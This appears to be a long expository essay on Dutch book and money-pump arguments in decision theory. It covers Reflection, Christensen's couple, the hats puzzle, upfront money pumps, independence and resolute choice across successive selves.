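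The first two bets amount to paying 0.75 for a ticket on landing, with a refund if the rover never launches. After a launch, the person in effect sells that ticket back for 0.50, losing 0.25. The third bet spreads this loss across both cases, so the person loses whether or not the rover launches. In general, the sure loss is P(E) times the gap between P(H | E) and the planned credence, here 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. If the planned credence is above P(H | E), the bookie reverses every bet except the third, which the person still buys.

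Skyrms (1993) points out in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments* that the converse of the theorem also holds. An agent that plans to conditionalize will trade later at prices equal to its present conditional credences, so each later bet has an expected value of zero by its present credences. The series of bets therefore cannot lose in every case, just as with bets made at a single time.

The bookie has to know the agent's plan and hear about the launch when the agent does. If the agent has no plan, the bookie cannot tell whether its later credence will be above or below 0.75, so he does not know whether to buy or sell today. Skyrms therefore treats coherence over time as a property of a strategy, meaning today's credences together with a rule for changing them, which cannot be judged just by comparing the agent's credences on two different days.

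### Reflection

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen extended the argument to credences about one's own future credences. Under his principle, Reflection, your present credence in H, conditional on your later credence in H being r, should be r. It follows that your present credence should equal your expected future credence. In the rover example, an agent that conditionalizes expects its credence in a landing to become 0.75 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Its expected future credence is therefore 0.3, the same as its present credence.

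Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Delia, who violates Reflection. She has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She may get drunk tonight, and she gives probability 0.2 to having credence 0.9 in this claim at ten o'clock. Being drunk gives her no evidence about kebabs, so her present credence in the claim, conditional on having credence 0.9 at ten, is still 0.7. Reflection requires it to be 0.9. The bookie offers her three bets.

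1. Early in the evening, Delia pays 0.04 for a ticket that pays 0.20 if her credence at ten is 0.9.
2. At the same time, she sells for 0.70 a ticket that pays 1 if kebabs are healthy. The sale is void if her credence at ten is anything other than 0.9.
3. At ten, if her credence is 0.9, she buys a ticket on the same claim for 0.90.

If her credence rises to 0.9, the payoffs of the two kebab tickets cancel. She loses 0.20 on their prices and gains 0.16 on the first bet, for a net loss of 0.04. If it does not, she loses the 0.04 she paid at the start. This book has the same structure as the rover book, with "Delia's credence becomes 0.9" in place of the launch. The loss is again the probability times the gap, 0.2 × 0.2.

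But Delia seems sensible. Other cases are worse for Reflection. William Talbott observed in 1991 that people who know what they had for breakfast today expect to be much less sure in a year, and Reflection requires them to doubt it now. In *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, Miller (2022) recounts a case from David Christensen in which the principle contradicts the probability axioms. Someone thinks there is a small chance that they will one day have credence 0.95 in the claim "none of my present credences is above 0.90". If that happens, the claim will be false, so the axioms require a conditional credence of 0 in it, whereas Reflection requires 0.95. Van Fraassen (1995) defended a more general version of the principle without relying on Dutch books. He compared most of the critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would impair his judgement.

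One can try to accept the argument for conditionalization but reject the one for Reflection. Mahtani holds that bets show incoherence only if they lose under every interpretation of their non-logical words, and Delia's bets can win if "credence" means something else. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, replies that people bet on propositions rather than on uninterpreted sentences. He objects instead that the bookie can carry out his strategy against Delia only if he can tell without error whether her credence at ten is 0.9, whereas a launch is a public event. If her credence is 0.9 but he thinks she is sober, he never offers the third bet, and she gains 0.86 if kebabs turn out to be unhealthy, so her loss is not sure. This defence works for people, whose credences are hard to read, but less well for a firm that publishes its prices.

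### Christensen's two bettors

Christensen raised a more fundamental objection in 1991: two people can together face a sure loss though neither is irrational. Suppose one person has credence 0.6 in an event and another has credence 0.4. A bookie sells the first a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the event happens, and buys the same ticket from the second for 0.40. If the event happens, he collects 1 from the second person and pays it to the first. If it doesn't, neither ticket pays. He gains 0.20 either way.

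In Christensen's own version, he is out shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 25 per cent and hers is 50 per cent. The bookie bets $1 against the husband's $3 that it will rain, then $2 against the wife's $2 that it will not. If it rains, he wins $3 and loses $2, and if it stays dry, he loses $1 and wins $2, so he gains $1 either way. The bookie can exploit the couple even if their credences are the same, provided the husband thinks his wife might be unduly pessimistic and would not adopt her credence on learning it. The husband then violates a principle Christensen called Solidarity, which is Reflection with a spouse in place of one's later self. Nobody thinks rationality requires Solidarity, but the bookie can construct the same kind of book against people who violate it.

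The same bets produce the same loss if the husband's own later self takes the wife's place. Christensen concluded that a sure loss cannot by itself show that a person's earlier and later credences ought to fit together, and that we need some independent reason to think they should. He did not extend this conclusion to Dutch books made at a single time, because those exploit one set of credences rather than an earlier and a later set. His conclusion leaves conditionalization, which he accepted, without its best-known defence.

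In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) think he misjudged what a Dutch book is evidence of. Their example is the silly principle that everyone should have credence 0.9 in "Q or not Q". A bookie can exploit someone who violates it by having credence 0.95, but only because the right credence is 1. The loss therefore doesn't support the principle, and the example is no objection to Dutch books. In their view, a Dutch book shows that something is wrong but not which rule would fix it. The couple's problem is that the husband does not trust his wife's judgement. This answers the charge that Dutch book arguments prove absurd principles, but it does not show that a lack of trust between two people is a fault in either of them.

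### What the bookie has to foresee

The analogy between a wife and a later self is also inexact. The couple's two credences exist at the same time, so the bookie can look at both before he bets. With one person, he has to know in advance which way the credence will move. In Mahtani's example, an agent has credence 0.5 in the morning that the cricket will be cancelled, and credence 0.75 by lunchtime, after storm clouds gather. A bookie who foresaw this could buy a ticket from the agent at 0.50, sell it back at 0.75 and gain 0.25. The agent has done nothing wrong, so Mahtani lets the bookie see the agent's credences only as they change.

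Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, asks why no industry has grown up to profit from forgetful people, whose credences also change. He answers that a series of bets counts against an agent only if, at each bet, the agent knows the terms of all the others and knows that they add up to a sure loss. Someone who will look at the sky tomorrow, and who hears today which bet they will then accept, can infer that they will see clouds. They will defer to their later self, raise their credence at once and refuse the first bet. A forgetful person who hears about the earlier bet can work out that they used to know better, so they will defer to their earlier self and refuse the second bet.

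The loss occurs only if neither self defers to the other. Suppose someone knows that a drug will convince them tomorrow that it is cloudy, and that by then they will have forgotten taking it. Today they pay £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it is not cloudy tomorrow. Tomorrow they pay £9 for a ticket that returns £11 if it is cloudy. They lose £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it is not, even though each self knows about the other's bet. A religious conversion can have the same effect without memory loss, if the convert interprets the same evidence differently afterwards.

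Bradley therefore suggests that an agent is coherent over time if its successive selves agree on which is better placed to judge, and the other defers. The same idea applies to subagents. A subagent that guesses the temperature and one that reads a thermometer can differ without risking a sure loss, as long as the first defers once it learns the reading. But Bradley allows that selves may rationally refuse to defer, for instance if the same evidence permits more than one credence. Refusing would then expose them to a sure loss even though neither has made a mistake.

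### What makes two bettors one agent

If the two people in Christensen's argument keep their money separate, neither faces a sure loss. The one with credence 0.6 pays 0.60 and gets back either 1 or nothing, and the other receives 0.40 and owes either 1 or nothing. Only someone who owns both balances is certain to lose the 0.20. In a related reply from 2013, which Easwaran and Stern quote, Darrell Rowbottom said that a couple with a joint account who could talk to each other, but kept making such bets, would be irrational in the ordinary sense of the word.

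Sharing gains and losses is not enough to make a group's sure loss irrational, though. Easwaran and Stern imagine two congressmen from the same party. Paul has credence 2/3 that the stock market will rise in March, and does something that gains the party one point in the polls if it rises and loses the party two if it falls. Mitch has credence 1/3, and does something that gains the party one point if the market falls and loses it two if the market rises. The party loses a point whatever happens, and since the two could have talked, Easwaran and Stern count this as a failure of rationality. If Mitch's place is taken by Sheldon, a billionaire who wants the same result as Paul but whom the law forbids to coordinate with him, the party still loses a point, but this is only bad luck. If the other person is Nancy, from the opposing party, the loss may even please her. People are therefore under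 pressure to cohere when they share some value that coherence would serve and can coordinate. The same is true of one person at different times.

Suppose a firm has two trading desks, one buying a ticket at 0.60 and the other selling it at 0.40. The desks share the firm's money and presumably its goals. If each can see the other's orders, the firm is at fault in the way Paul and Mitch are. If they can't, neither desk has failed to do anything it could have done, and the criticism applies to whoever organised the firm. Easwaran and Stern similarly think that groups often ought to make it possible for their members to coordinate.

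Easwaran and Stern argue that even a shared plan of action would require Paul and Mitch to share credences. The two do not know what choices each will face, so they have to agree in advance on what ratio of gain to loss is worth accepting, and a credence supplies that ratio. Members can use these "institutional credences", as Easwaran and Stern call them, for the group's business while keeping private ones. Of the replies to Christensen, this seems the most useful for composite agents. It requires the two desks to trade from one list of prices but lets their analysts disagree. It does not settle which prices to list, which is the problem of pooling.

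A parallel argument replaces money with error, defined as the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Two people with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 have a total error of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. If both moved to 0.5, the total would be 0.50. Colleagues on one research project have a reason to care about that total. Easwaran and Stern contrast them with two rival fossil hunters, one 80 per cent sure that a skull belongs at one end of a skeleton and the other 80 per cent sure that it belongs at the opposite end. The rivals would cut their total error from 0.68 to 0.50 by both moving to 50 per cent, but neither cares how accurate the other is.

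Someone might instead say that people are responsible for their later selves in a way they are not for strangers. This could mean that I will have to pay tomorrow for the bets I make today, which is the shared purse case again. It could also mean that I can guide my later self through memory and intention, but that is a form of coordination, and it can fail. Saul, after his conversion on the road to Damascus, may see his earlier self as a competitor. Someone who drank too much cannot bring this morning's credences into line with what they learned last night. Easwaran and Stern leave open whether such a person "could" have been coherent, because the later self could not, but the earlier self could have stayed sober. The same ambiguity arises when one subagent passes another a damaged record that the second cannot repair, though the whole system could have kept a copy.

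On this view, being one person has no special importance. Easwaran and Stern borrow a case from Lewis, whom they call David. He believes that the main street runs roughly east-west, that the railway runs roughly north-south, and that the two are roughly parallel. He uses one belief for walking around town and the other for catching trains, so the contradiction does him no harm. They suggest that he may not be required to be coherent, even at a single moment. That seems too lenient if a bookie offers him bets. David would pay for bets on all three claims with the same money, and he could compare them, so by Easwaran and Stern's own two conditions he would have reason to make his beliefs coherent.

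Miller starts from the same likeness between one person over time and two people as Christensen does, but draws the opposite conclusion. In computer science, a Byzantine fault occurs when a component gives arbitrary results, perhaps different ones to different parts of the system, and the system cannot detect the error. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that unless messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, a system needs at least 3t + 1 components to reach agreement despite t faulty ones. Two components, or an earlier and a later self, therefore cannot cope with even one fault. Miller argues that all Dutch books, whether at one time, over time or between peers, come from uncorrected faults of this kind, so we have no principled basis for counting only Dutch books at one time against an agent. The comparison suits components that ought to report the same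 value, but components that have received different evidence may disagree even when none is faulty.

### The puzzle of the hats

Bovens and Rabinowicz give such a case. Alice, Barbara and Carol each put on a hat in the dark. A separate toss of a fair coin has decided whether each hat is black or white. When the lights come on, each will see the other two hats but not her own. The three share their money and want only to increase it, but each can bet on the group's behalf without consulting the others. They start with the same credences, update by conditionalization and know all this about one another.

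The bets concern the claim that the hats are not all the same colour. Six of the eight equally likely combinations make it true, so in the dark everyone has credence 3/4. The bookie sells the group a ticket that pays $4 if the claim is true, for the fair price of $3. Then the lights come on. Anyone who sees one black and one white hat knows that the claim is true. Anyone who sees two hats of the same colour has credence 1/2, because her own hat is equally likely to match them or not. At least one person is always in this position. The bookie offers to buy the ticket back from her for $2, which is fair by her credence. If she sells, the group has lost $1 for certain.

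Bovens and Rabinowicz first thought this was a paradox in which individually rational people with a common goal are collectively irrational, but they later found a mistake in the reasoning. Suppose Alice sees two hats of the same colour, and the others will also offer to sell whenever they see two of the same colour. The table shows what the group gains or loses from the second trade.

| | Hats not all the same | Hats all the same | Average by Alice's credence |
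|---|---|---|---|
| Alice offers to sell | −$2 | +$2 | 0 |
| Alice stays back | 0 | +$2 | +$1 |

If the hats differ, Alice is the only willing seller, and her offer loses the group $2, the $4 payout less the $2 price. If they are all the same, Barbara and Carol are also willing to sell, and the group gets its $2 without her. She should therefore not offer to sell. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so "sell when you see two matching hats" is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody has reason to depart alone). Never offering to sell is an equilibrium for the three of them, and it remains one if each might occasionally offer by mistake. The bookie cannot count on finding a seller, so he no longer has a sure profit.

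The mistaken assumption is that a person's credence is the price at which she will trade. Alice's credence is 1/2. But if everyone were willing to sell at their own credence, and the bookie picked at random among the volunteers, he would be certain to pick Alice if the hats differ and would have only a one-in-three chance of picking her if they match. By Bayes' rule, given that he has picked her, the claim has probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. The ticket she was about to sell for $2 is therefore worth $3, which is what the group paid for it.

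The bookie had an advantage because he could choose which member to trade with. If only Alice could trade, he would find a seller only half the time. The other half of the time, she would see two hats of different colors, and the group would keep a winning ticket and make $1. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that the book works if there can be only one willing seller whenever the bookie needs one, as with Christensen's couple. They also restrict the group version of Reflection, so that a member should defer to another only if she considers the other rational, with the same starting credences and at least as much evidence as everyone else. Nobody qualifies in the hats case, since the person with credence 1/2 cannot see her own hat.

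The puzzle does not depend on the passage of time. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a version in which a fourth woman, who has no hat and sees none, buys the first ticket while one of the other three sells the second. Subagents with separate sensors could be in the same position. If each trades whenever its own credence makes the price fair, a bookie who can approach all of them will deal with whichever has the lowest credence. They could remove the disagreement by sharing what they see. If they cannot, they can still avoid the sure loss by agreeing, before they see anything, never to sell the ticket for less than $3, without any subagent having to change its credence.

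## Money pumps against agents who look ahead, from 1988

Mr. S. kept paying the head of department because he judged each offer as if no other would follow. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees "which way the wind is blowing" can turn down an offer and stop the pump. Later arguments therefore assume an agent who knows every possible offer before the first one arrives.

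### How foresight stops the 1955 pump

Let A be the full professorship, B the associate one, C the assistant one, and A− the full professorship less a small payment. Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He also prefers A− to B, and C to A−. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, simplify the original story so that only the last trade requires a payment. Mr. S. starts with A. He is first offered a swap of A for C, then C for B, and then B for A−. If he refuses any offer, the trading ends.

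Backward induction means predicting one's last choice first and working back to the present one.

1. At the third offer, Mr. S. would hold B. He prefers A−, so he would accept.
2. At the second offer, he would hold C. If he accepted, he would go on to accept the third offer too and end up with A−. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
3. At the first offer, he holds A. If he accepts, he will refuse the next offer and keep C. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.

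He makes one trade, stops at C and pays nothing. Rabinowicz gives a general reason for this in *Money Pump with Foresight*. If refusing the first offer ends the trading, an agent who correctly predicts its own choices will accept only if it prefers the final result to what it already has.

The outcome depends on how the agent handles a series of choices, and there are four main ways.

| Kind of choice | How the agent decides | What Mr. S. does | Result |
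|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Treats each offer as the only one. | Accepts all three offers. | A− |
| Naive | Picks a plan with an acceptable result and starts on it, without asking whether it will keep to it. | May plan to stop at B, but accepts the third offer when it comes. | A− |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices by backward induction. | Accepts the first offer and refuses the second. | C |
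| Resolute | Picks a plan with an acceptable result and carries it out, even against a later preference. | May plan to stop at B, and does. | B |

Naive and resolute agents have to choose among A, A−, B and C all at once, although for each of them, Mr. S. prefers one of the others. Gustafsson suggests excluding an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. This rule excludes A−, because A beats A− and also beats B, the only option A− beats, and it leaves A, B and C. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "vicious" if the agent has no acceptable choice from the whole set. A resolute agent with such a cycle would have no plan to adopt.

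An agent's preferences can form a cycle even with little disagreement inside the agent. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, an agent compares 100 options in 100 respects and prefers whichever of two options is better in more respects. He arranges the rankings so that each option after the first beats the one before it in 99 respects, and the first beats the hundredth in 99. If each respect were a subagent with one vote, the agent's preferences would form a cycle even though 99 of the 100 subagents agreed at every step.

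### Pumps that survive foresight

Backward induction protects Mr. S. only because a refusal ends the trading. In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works if the exploiter is persistent. The head of department now makes exactly three offers, and if Mr. S. refuses one, the head repeats it at the next turn. The number of offers Mr. S. accepts determines what he ends up with: A for none, C for one, B for two and A− for three.

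He will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because he prefers what it gives him and no other offer follows. At the second offer, he therefore knows that accepting will lead to one more trade in total than refusing. He prefers the result of each extra trade, so he will accept that offer too. At the first offer, accepting leads to three trades and A−, while refusing leads to two trades and B. He prefers A− to B, so he accepts all three offers and pays for the job he started with.

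This pump relies on Mr. S. trusting his own rationality even after he has made an irrational choice. Suppose he expects to make mistakes and end up with C if he accepts the first offer, but to choose well and get B if he refuses it. He prefers B to C, so he refuses and avoids the pump. Given these expectations, accepting would have been irrational, so he expects to make mistakes only after he has already made one. Gustafsson thinks rationality cannot plausibly require him to trust himself more than this. Rabinowicz had suggested that in a short pump the agent could dismiss an earlier lapse as an isolated error, but the agent need not do so.

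Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tries to avoid backward induction altogether. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and the exploiter offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A at a small price. Each trade improves the agent's holdings whether or not it makes the others, so it accepts all three and ends up with the same three units and less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that this works only if the goods come in interchangeable units and the agent's earlier choices do not affect its later ones.

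In their own solution, the upfront money pump, the agent pays at the beginning. Mr. S. again starts with A and can receive three offers, but trading now ends as soon as he accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay to keep A | A− | B, from the second offer | Accepts |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, from the third offer | Would accept |
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Would accept |

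The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the third offer, Mr. S. would take C rather than keep A. At the second, he would take B to avoid ending up with C. At the first, he pays for A to avoid ending up with B. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but he knows he would not refuse the third.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so weaker assumptions are enough. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that an agent who has made no irrational choices remains rational and trusts itself to stay rational as long as it makes none. The proof has two steps.

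1. Suppose Mr. S. could rationally refuse the first two offers. He would still be rational at the third and would take C. But at the second offer he could foresee this and take B, which he prefers. So he could not rationally refuse the second offer after all.
2. Suppose he could rationally refuse the first offer. He would still be rational at the second and, by the first step, would take B. But at the first offer he could foresee this and take A−, which he prefers. So he cannot rationally refuse the first offer either.

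The agent never has to trust himself after a mistake. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) had already described a case with this kind of early stopping, but there the agent only missed a certain gain, whereas in the upfront pump he pays.

The payment can also be large. Suppose Mr. S. would always pay one cent more to move to the option he prefers, however much he had already paid. From last to first, the offers are C for $0.01, B for $0.02, A for $0.03, and so on up to A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, he accepts the first offer.

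An agent might try to protect itself by never taking a step that may lead to something it would not choose from the full set of options. Gustafsson calls this policy self-regulation. Under it, Mr. S. would refuse to pay for A and end up with B, but the two-step proof shows that this refusal is irrational given his preferences. Gustafsson also describes a pump in which the policy does not help. The agent holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of A, B and C, and can pay a small fee now to be left alone. If it doesn't, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer, for twice the fee, to swap the prize for the one the agent prefers to it. The agent foresees that it will accept the swap whichever prize it draws. It would then still have equal chances of A, B and C, but at double the price, so it pays the single fee now. It would choose neither result from the full set, so self-regulation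 gives it no basis for choosing between them.

These pumps work only against cycles of strict preference. To cover agents who are indifferent at some steps, Gustafsson uses lotteries over the options to turn the indifference into strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, replies that this can fail if the agent's preferences among the options depend on how the lottery comes out.

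Rabinowicz accepts that looking ahead does not save an agent with cyclic preferences, but denies that this alone makes the preferences irrational. He compares the agent to someone who expects to be brainwashed. Delia, who may get drunk and become too confident about kebabs, is in a similar position. She could refuse the early bets if this made the bookie give up, but suppose he will offer her the last bet tonight whatever she does now. She expects to accept it if her credence rises, and she cannot prevent that. The early bets are fair by her present credences, so a tiny bonus on each is enough to make her take them, and she can foresee a sure loss. If her present credences are nevertheless sensible, being exploitable does not prove that she is irrational. Rabinowicz concedes that the cases differ, since Delia expects her judgement to get worse, whereas Mr. S. expects to have exactly the same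 preferences at the third offer as at the first. That difference seems important, because Mr. S. already has the preferences that lead to his loss.

### A lottery ticket that costs money to keep

An agent violates the independence axiom if it prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Gustafsson's money pump against such preferences uses a two-stage lottery.

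The agent holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss. Heads pays $3 million and every other result pays nothing, so the ticket gives a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The exploiter offers to go away for a small payment, say $100. If the agent refuses and then reaches the toss, the exploiter will offer $1 million for the ticket.

| Plan | If the agent misses the toss (1/3) | If it reaches the toss (2/3) | Overall |
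|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 now | Loses $100 | Toss for $3 million, less $100 | One-in-three chance of $3 million, less $100 |
| Refuse, then take the $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Two-in-three chance of $1 million |
| Refuse both offers | Nothing | Toss for $3 million | One-in-three chance of $3 million |

The agent knows that if it reaches the toss, it will take the $1 million, so refusing to pay would give it a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even at a cost of $100, so it pays. Whatever happens in the lottery, it ends up $100 worse off than if it had refused both offers. An expected-utility maximiser would not do this, because the two-in-three chance of reaching the toss scales down the utilities of both options by the same factor and so cannot reverse their order.

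The pump works only if the agent's preference reverses. If the agent merely becomes indifferent once both options are mixed with the same third prospect, Gustafsson needs further assumptions to derive a reversal, including transitivity and the principle that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the lottery worse. The forum post *Money pumping* notes that an exploiter can return an agent with cyclic preferences to where it began and start again, whereas an agent that violates independence loses only once per lottery.

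Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence without assuming that anyone tries to exploit the agent. He considers a rule that tells an agent which choices are acceptable in every finite decision tree. His first premise is that only consequences matter, so if two trees make the same results available, the rule must lead to the same results in both. His second is that at any point in a tree, the rule must treat the rest of the tree as if it were the whole problem. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain-language summary of the theorem. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, and Hammond endorsed it.

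The lottery ticket shows how these premises lead to independence. By the second premise, an agent that reaches the toss must take the $1 million, as it would if the toss were the whole problem. If it chooses only at that point, it therefore gets a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If it has to commit itself before the lottery starts, the same two results are available, so the first premise requires the same choice. But it prefers the one-in-three chance of $3 million, so it must break one of the premises. A sophisticated agent breaks the first, because what it gets depends on when it has to choose. A resolute agent breaks the second, because it turns down $1 million at the toss to carry out its plan.

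### Why continuity has no true pump

Hammond has to assume continuity separately. Gustafsson looks for a money pump against someone who violates it by refusing any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar. Suppose they have two bars and a one-in-a-billion risk of sudden death. They would give up a whole bar to remove the risk, so they would also give up half of one. They would do the same if the risk were one in a trillion or smaller. The exploiter therefore gets half a bar for protection he will almost certainly never have to provide.

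But this person's payment buys something they did not already have, the removal of a small risk of death. This is true however small the risk is, so the loss is never certain. Gustafsson therefore needs an extra principle, that a rational agent does not pay a fixed amount when it is arbitrarily likely to get only what it already had. He grants that this may be less plausible than the principle behind the other pumps. In the reverse case, an agent pays a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of a wonderful prize. If it values the prize infinitely, it should presumably pay any finite price, which he calls fanatical. That may be a good reason to reject such preferences, but it is a judgement about how much a small chance is worth. An agent that violates continuity but obeys the other three axioms is not open to a sure loss from these trades.

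### Describing the outcomes more finely

Mr. S. might object that the upfront pump relies on a wrong description of what he cares about. He prefers A− to B in general, but he prefers B to "A− when I could have had A for free". If that counts as a separate outcome from plain A−, he can refuse to pay at the first offer and end up with B.

Sometimes a finer description is clearly right. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering. But they prefer going mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. The apparent cycle disappears once we distinguish staying at home from staying at home as a coward.

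Regret might help the owner of the lottery ticket in the same way. Winning nothing after turning down $1 million may feel much worse than simply losing a lottery. If so, a ticket is worse with the exploiter's later offer attached, and the owner gets something of value by paying $100 to remove that offer. Hammond's theorem allows for this, but only if regret is counted among the consequences from the start.

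Any series of choices would satisfy the axioms if there were no limit on such descriptions, because we could always redescribe an apparent violation. Gustafsson limits them by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that a rational agent would not care about being pumped for its own sake. In the 1955 pump, when Mr. S. has to choose between B and A−, he can no longer get A for free. That lost opportunity is a sunk cost, a loss that no present choice can undo.

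The upfront pump is harder for Gustafsson, because Mr. S. can still keep A at the first offer. He replies that after the first refusal no further pumping is possible, so Mr. S. would return to his ordinary preferences and take B. Since Mr. S. can predict this, he should already regard A as lost. It would be odd for him to give up A−, which he prefers to B, out of regret for an option he knows he would not have kept.

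This seems right about Mr. S., but it makes the pumps depend on a prior judgement about what a rational agent may care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that he departs here from a purely formal theory of choice. Someone who thinks regret is reasonable to avoid can accept every step of the independence pump and still deny that the ticket's owner paid for nothing.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute Mr. S. decides at the start to refuse all three offers in the upfront pump. Without this plan he would take C at the third offer, but with it he keeps A, so he never has to pay. Resolute choice conflicts with decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still be reached. Backward induction relies on this principle, because it treats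 the third offer as if it were the whole problem.

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking attractive once someone explains how it works. If Mr. S. still prefers C at the third offer but chooses A anyway, he acts against a preference that already takes account of everything he cares about. He made the plan so that he would not pay for A or settle for B, but at the third offer his only alternative to A is C, which he prefers.

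Perhaps instead Mr. S. comes to prefer A to C because he has adopted the plan, which is how Rabinowicz understands McClennen. Gustafsson replies that if Mr. S. has to change his preferences to escape, the original ones look irrational after all, so the argument against cyclic preferences succeeds even though the exploiter gets no money. Or Mr. S. might want to keep to the plan for its own sake. This again describes the outcomes more finely, and Gustafsson sees no reason for Mr. S. to care, at the third offer, about the mere fact that he once made a plan.

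Another possibility is that adopting the plan leaves Mr. S. unable to accept later offers. Gustafsson answers that binding oneself this way is an extra option that the original pump did not include. If we add it, we can also attach a cost high enough to make it unattractive, and the pump works again. Rabinowicz disagrees with this way of representing resolute agents in general. In his view a resolute agent, unlike a robot, could accept each offer it meets but decides not to, so its ability to keep to plans does not change the problem it faces.

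Gustafsson's first reply will not persuade McClennen, because it assumes that only the options still open matter, which McClennen denies. All the replies concern whether cyclic preferences are rational, and none shows that an agent with such preferences will lose money. If the agent can keep to a plan at no cost, and has some acceptable plan to choose, it loses nothing to these pumps. It therefore needs acyclic preferences to avoid exploitation only if it decides afresh at each step or if commitment costs too much.

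### An agreement among successive selves

McClennen's *Rethinking rational cooperation* presents the 1990 theory as an account of how rational agents coordinate with their own future selves. In this account, each offer goes to a different self, and a plan is an agreement among the selves. Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) gives an example in which such an agreement would help all of them. We can fill in the amounts as follows.

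An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown odds values a bet that pays $100 on red at $33.33, but values the same bet on black or on yellow at only $25. They can bet now or wait for a coin toss. If they bet now, they get $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the $100 is one in three whatever the proportions, so this bet is worth $34.33 to them. If they wait, they can choose after the toss between a bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $2 for certain plus $100 on black after heads or on yellow after tails.

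Waiting and then taking the second bet pays $1 more than betting now in every case. But once the coin has landed, they value that bet at only $27 and the bet on red at $33.33. They foresee that they would choose red, so they compare $33.33 for waiting with $34.33 for betting now, and choose to bet now, even though that plan is dominated.

Both selves would gain from an agreement to wait and take the second bet. The earlier self values the agreed plan at $35.33, a dollar more than betting now. After heads, the later self values the agreed bet at $27, compared with $26 for the bet made earlier. But the later self would do better still by breaking the agreement and betting on red. The upfront pump has the same structure. Mr. S. prefers A to A− at every stage, so an agreement to refuse all offers would suit each of his selves better than paying. But the self who gets the third offer would rather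 have C.

Jaffray argues that successive selves are better placed to cooperate than strangers, because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He also allows their willingness to be limited, with each self accepting a plan only if it gives up no more than a fixed amount compared with the best plan it could enforce. In the example, the later self gives up $6.33, so the agreement fails if its limit is $5.

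According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen held that the later self has a reason to keep the earlier one's resolution when resolute choice gives the best result for the selves together. That explains why the selves would want an agreement, but not why the last self would honour it after the others have done their part. The last self would need something to lose by breaking it. If the same person will face many such problems, breaking one plan may make later plans less credible, and the selves who come after will be worse off. In a single upfront pump, there are no later offers where this loss of credibility could do harm.

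The philosopher Natalie Gold thinks that ordinary decision theory cannot account for willpower, because earlier selves can try to influence later ones but no self can rationally resist its own preference. She adds team reasoning, a theory of how members of a group cooperate by treating the group as an agent. A later self that reasons as a team member asks what the whole person should do, and keeps the agreement as its part in doing it. This works if the self already identifies with the whole person, which a clever exploiter would try to prevent.

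Rabinowicz takes a middle position, in which a "wise" agent considers only plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them. An agent with strong self-control can plan to refuse all three offers, but one that lacks self-control has to choose as a sophisticated agent would, and is vulnerable to the upfront pump. Rabinowicz regards self-control as desirable but not rationally required, because each decision can depend only on the beliefs, values and powers the agent has at the time.

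He supports this by comparing the selves with a married couple, as Christensen did for credences. Among three goods X, Y and Z, the wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. They own everything jointly, but each can trade alone. An exploiter gives the wife Y for X, then the husband Z for Y, then the wife X for Z, charging a small fee each time. The couple end up with the good they started with and less money. Their combined trades form a cycle, although neither has cyclic preferences. The exploitation depends on each being free to act alone. If every trade needed both signatures, the wife would block the second one, because she prefers Y to Z.

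## Agents that are unsure of their own beliefs, from 2016

To escape the 1955 pump, Mr. S. has to predict what he will choose at the last offer. This requires an accurate self-model, meaning correct beliefs about his own credences and choices. A program that reasons about its own code, or a system whose components cannot inspect one another, may lack one. Some of the facts such an agent doesn't know are logical ones, since the output of a known program follows from its code even if nobody has time to run it.

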